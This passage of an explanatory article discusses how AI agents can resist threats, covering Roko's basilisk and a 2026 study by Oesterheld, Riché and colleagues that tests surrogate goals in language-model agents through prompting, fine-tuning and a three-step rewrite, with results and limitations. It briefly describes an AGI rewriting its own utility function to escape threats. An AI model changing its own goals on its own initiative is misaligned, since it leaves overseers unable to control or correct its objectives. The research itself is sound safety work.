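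A promise never to give in to threats is harder to believe from a person than from a program, because people can't show anyone their source code. Refusal is still easy to recommend against Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew of it but didn't help create it. Refusing requires no sacrifice today, and a future AI that understood this policy would have nothing to gain by punishing anyone.

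### Aiming threats at something harmless

An AI system might also change its goals. In the paperclip example, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that the AI could rewrite its goals so that giving in to such threats no longer served them. A less drastic idea is to add a surrogate goal, an extra goal for threats to target instead of anything its owner cares about.

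Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of a business owner, Bob, whose AI agent makes decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent in advance to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to make the agent give in.

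Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and his agent refuses 40 per cent of such demands. If Alice always carries out her threat after a refusal, Bob loses an average of $200 per demand to the advertising. If she threatens to burn her money instead, he loses nothing when she carries out the threat. A surrogate goal therefore protects him from carried-out threats, but he still has to leave the market as often as before.

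Alice is no worse off under this arrangement, so she has less reason to fight it than to fight a policy of never giving in. But she has to believe that the agent really minds if she burns her money, and if both threats work equally well, she has no reason to switch. To give her one, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original kind of threat. If Alice doesn't notice the surrogate goal, though, the agent will refuse more often and Bob may suffer more of the advertising.

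They tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal in 101 scenarios, most of them about threats to a person or business. In one, a fraudulent company pressed a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing. It threatened either to spread damaging rumours about him or to burn the same amount of its own money. A model following the surrogate goal should have given in to both threats equally often. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the models should have ignored.

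The researchers compared a prompt that explained the surrogate goal with fine-tuning (further training on examples). They also tried a three-step procedure. A model first checked for a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. Finally, a model responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original, so it couldn't refuse just because burning money was harmless.

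| Method | Responded alike to both kinds of threat | Change in behaviour where money might burn but nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much less well than the other methods | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Almost as well as fine-tuning | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column gives the approximate percentage-point change in how likely a model was to prevent the money from burning. A large change is undesirable because Bob doesn't want his agent to waste effort saving strangers' money. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

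The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by the time the results appeared, and the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5 in April 2024. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, and models often gave in to pointless threats. The researchers changed the instructions to correct both problems, so the results don't show how the models would have responded to threats without this guidance.

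The scenarios also let the models only give in or refuse. A real agent might respond to a threat by calling the police or running its own advertisements, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. More importantly, the threats were written into the scenarios, so no threatener had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal. The experiments show that a model can treat a harmless loss much like a harmful one, but not that a real Alice would choose to burn her money.
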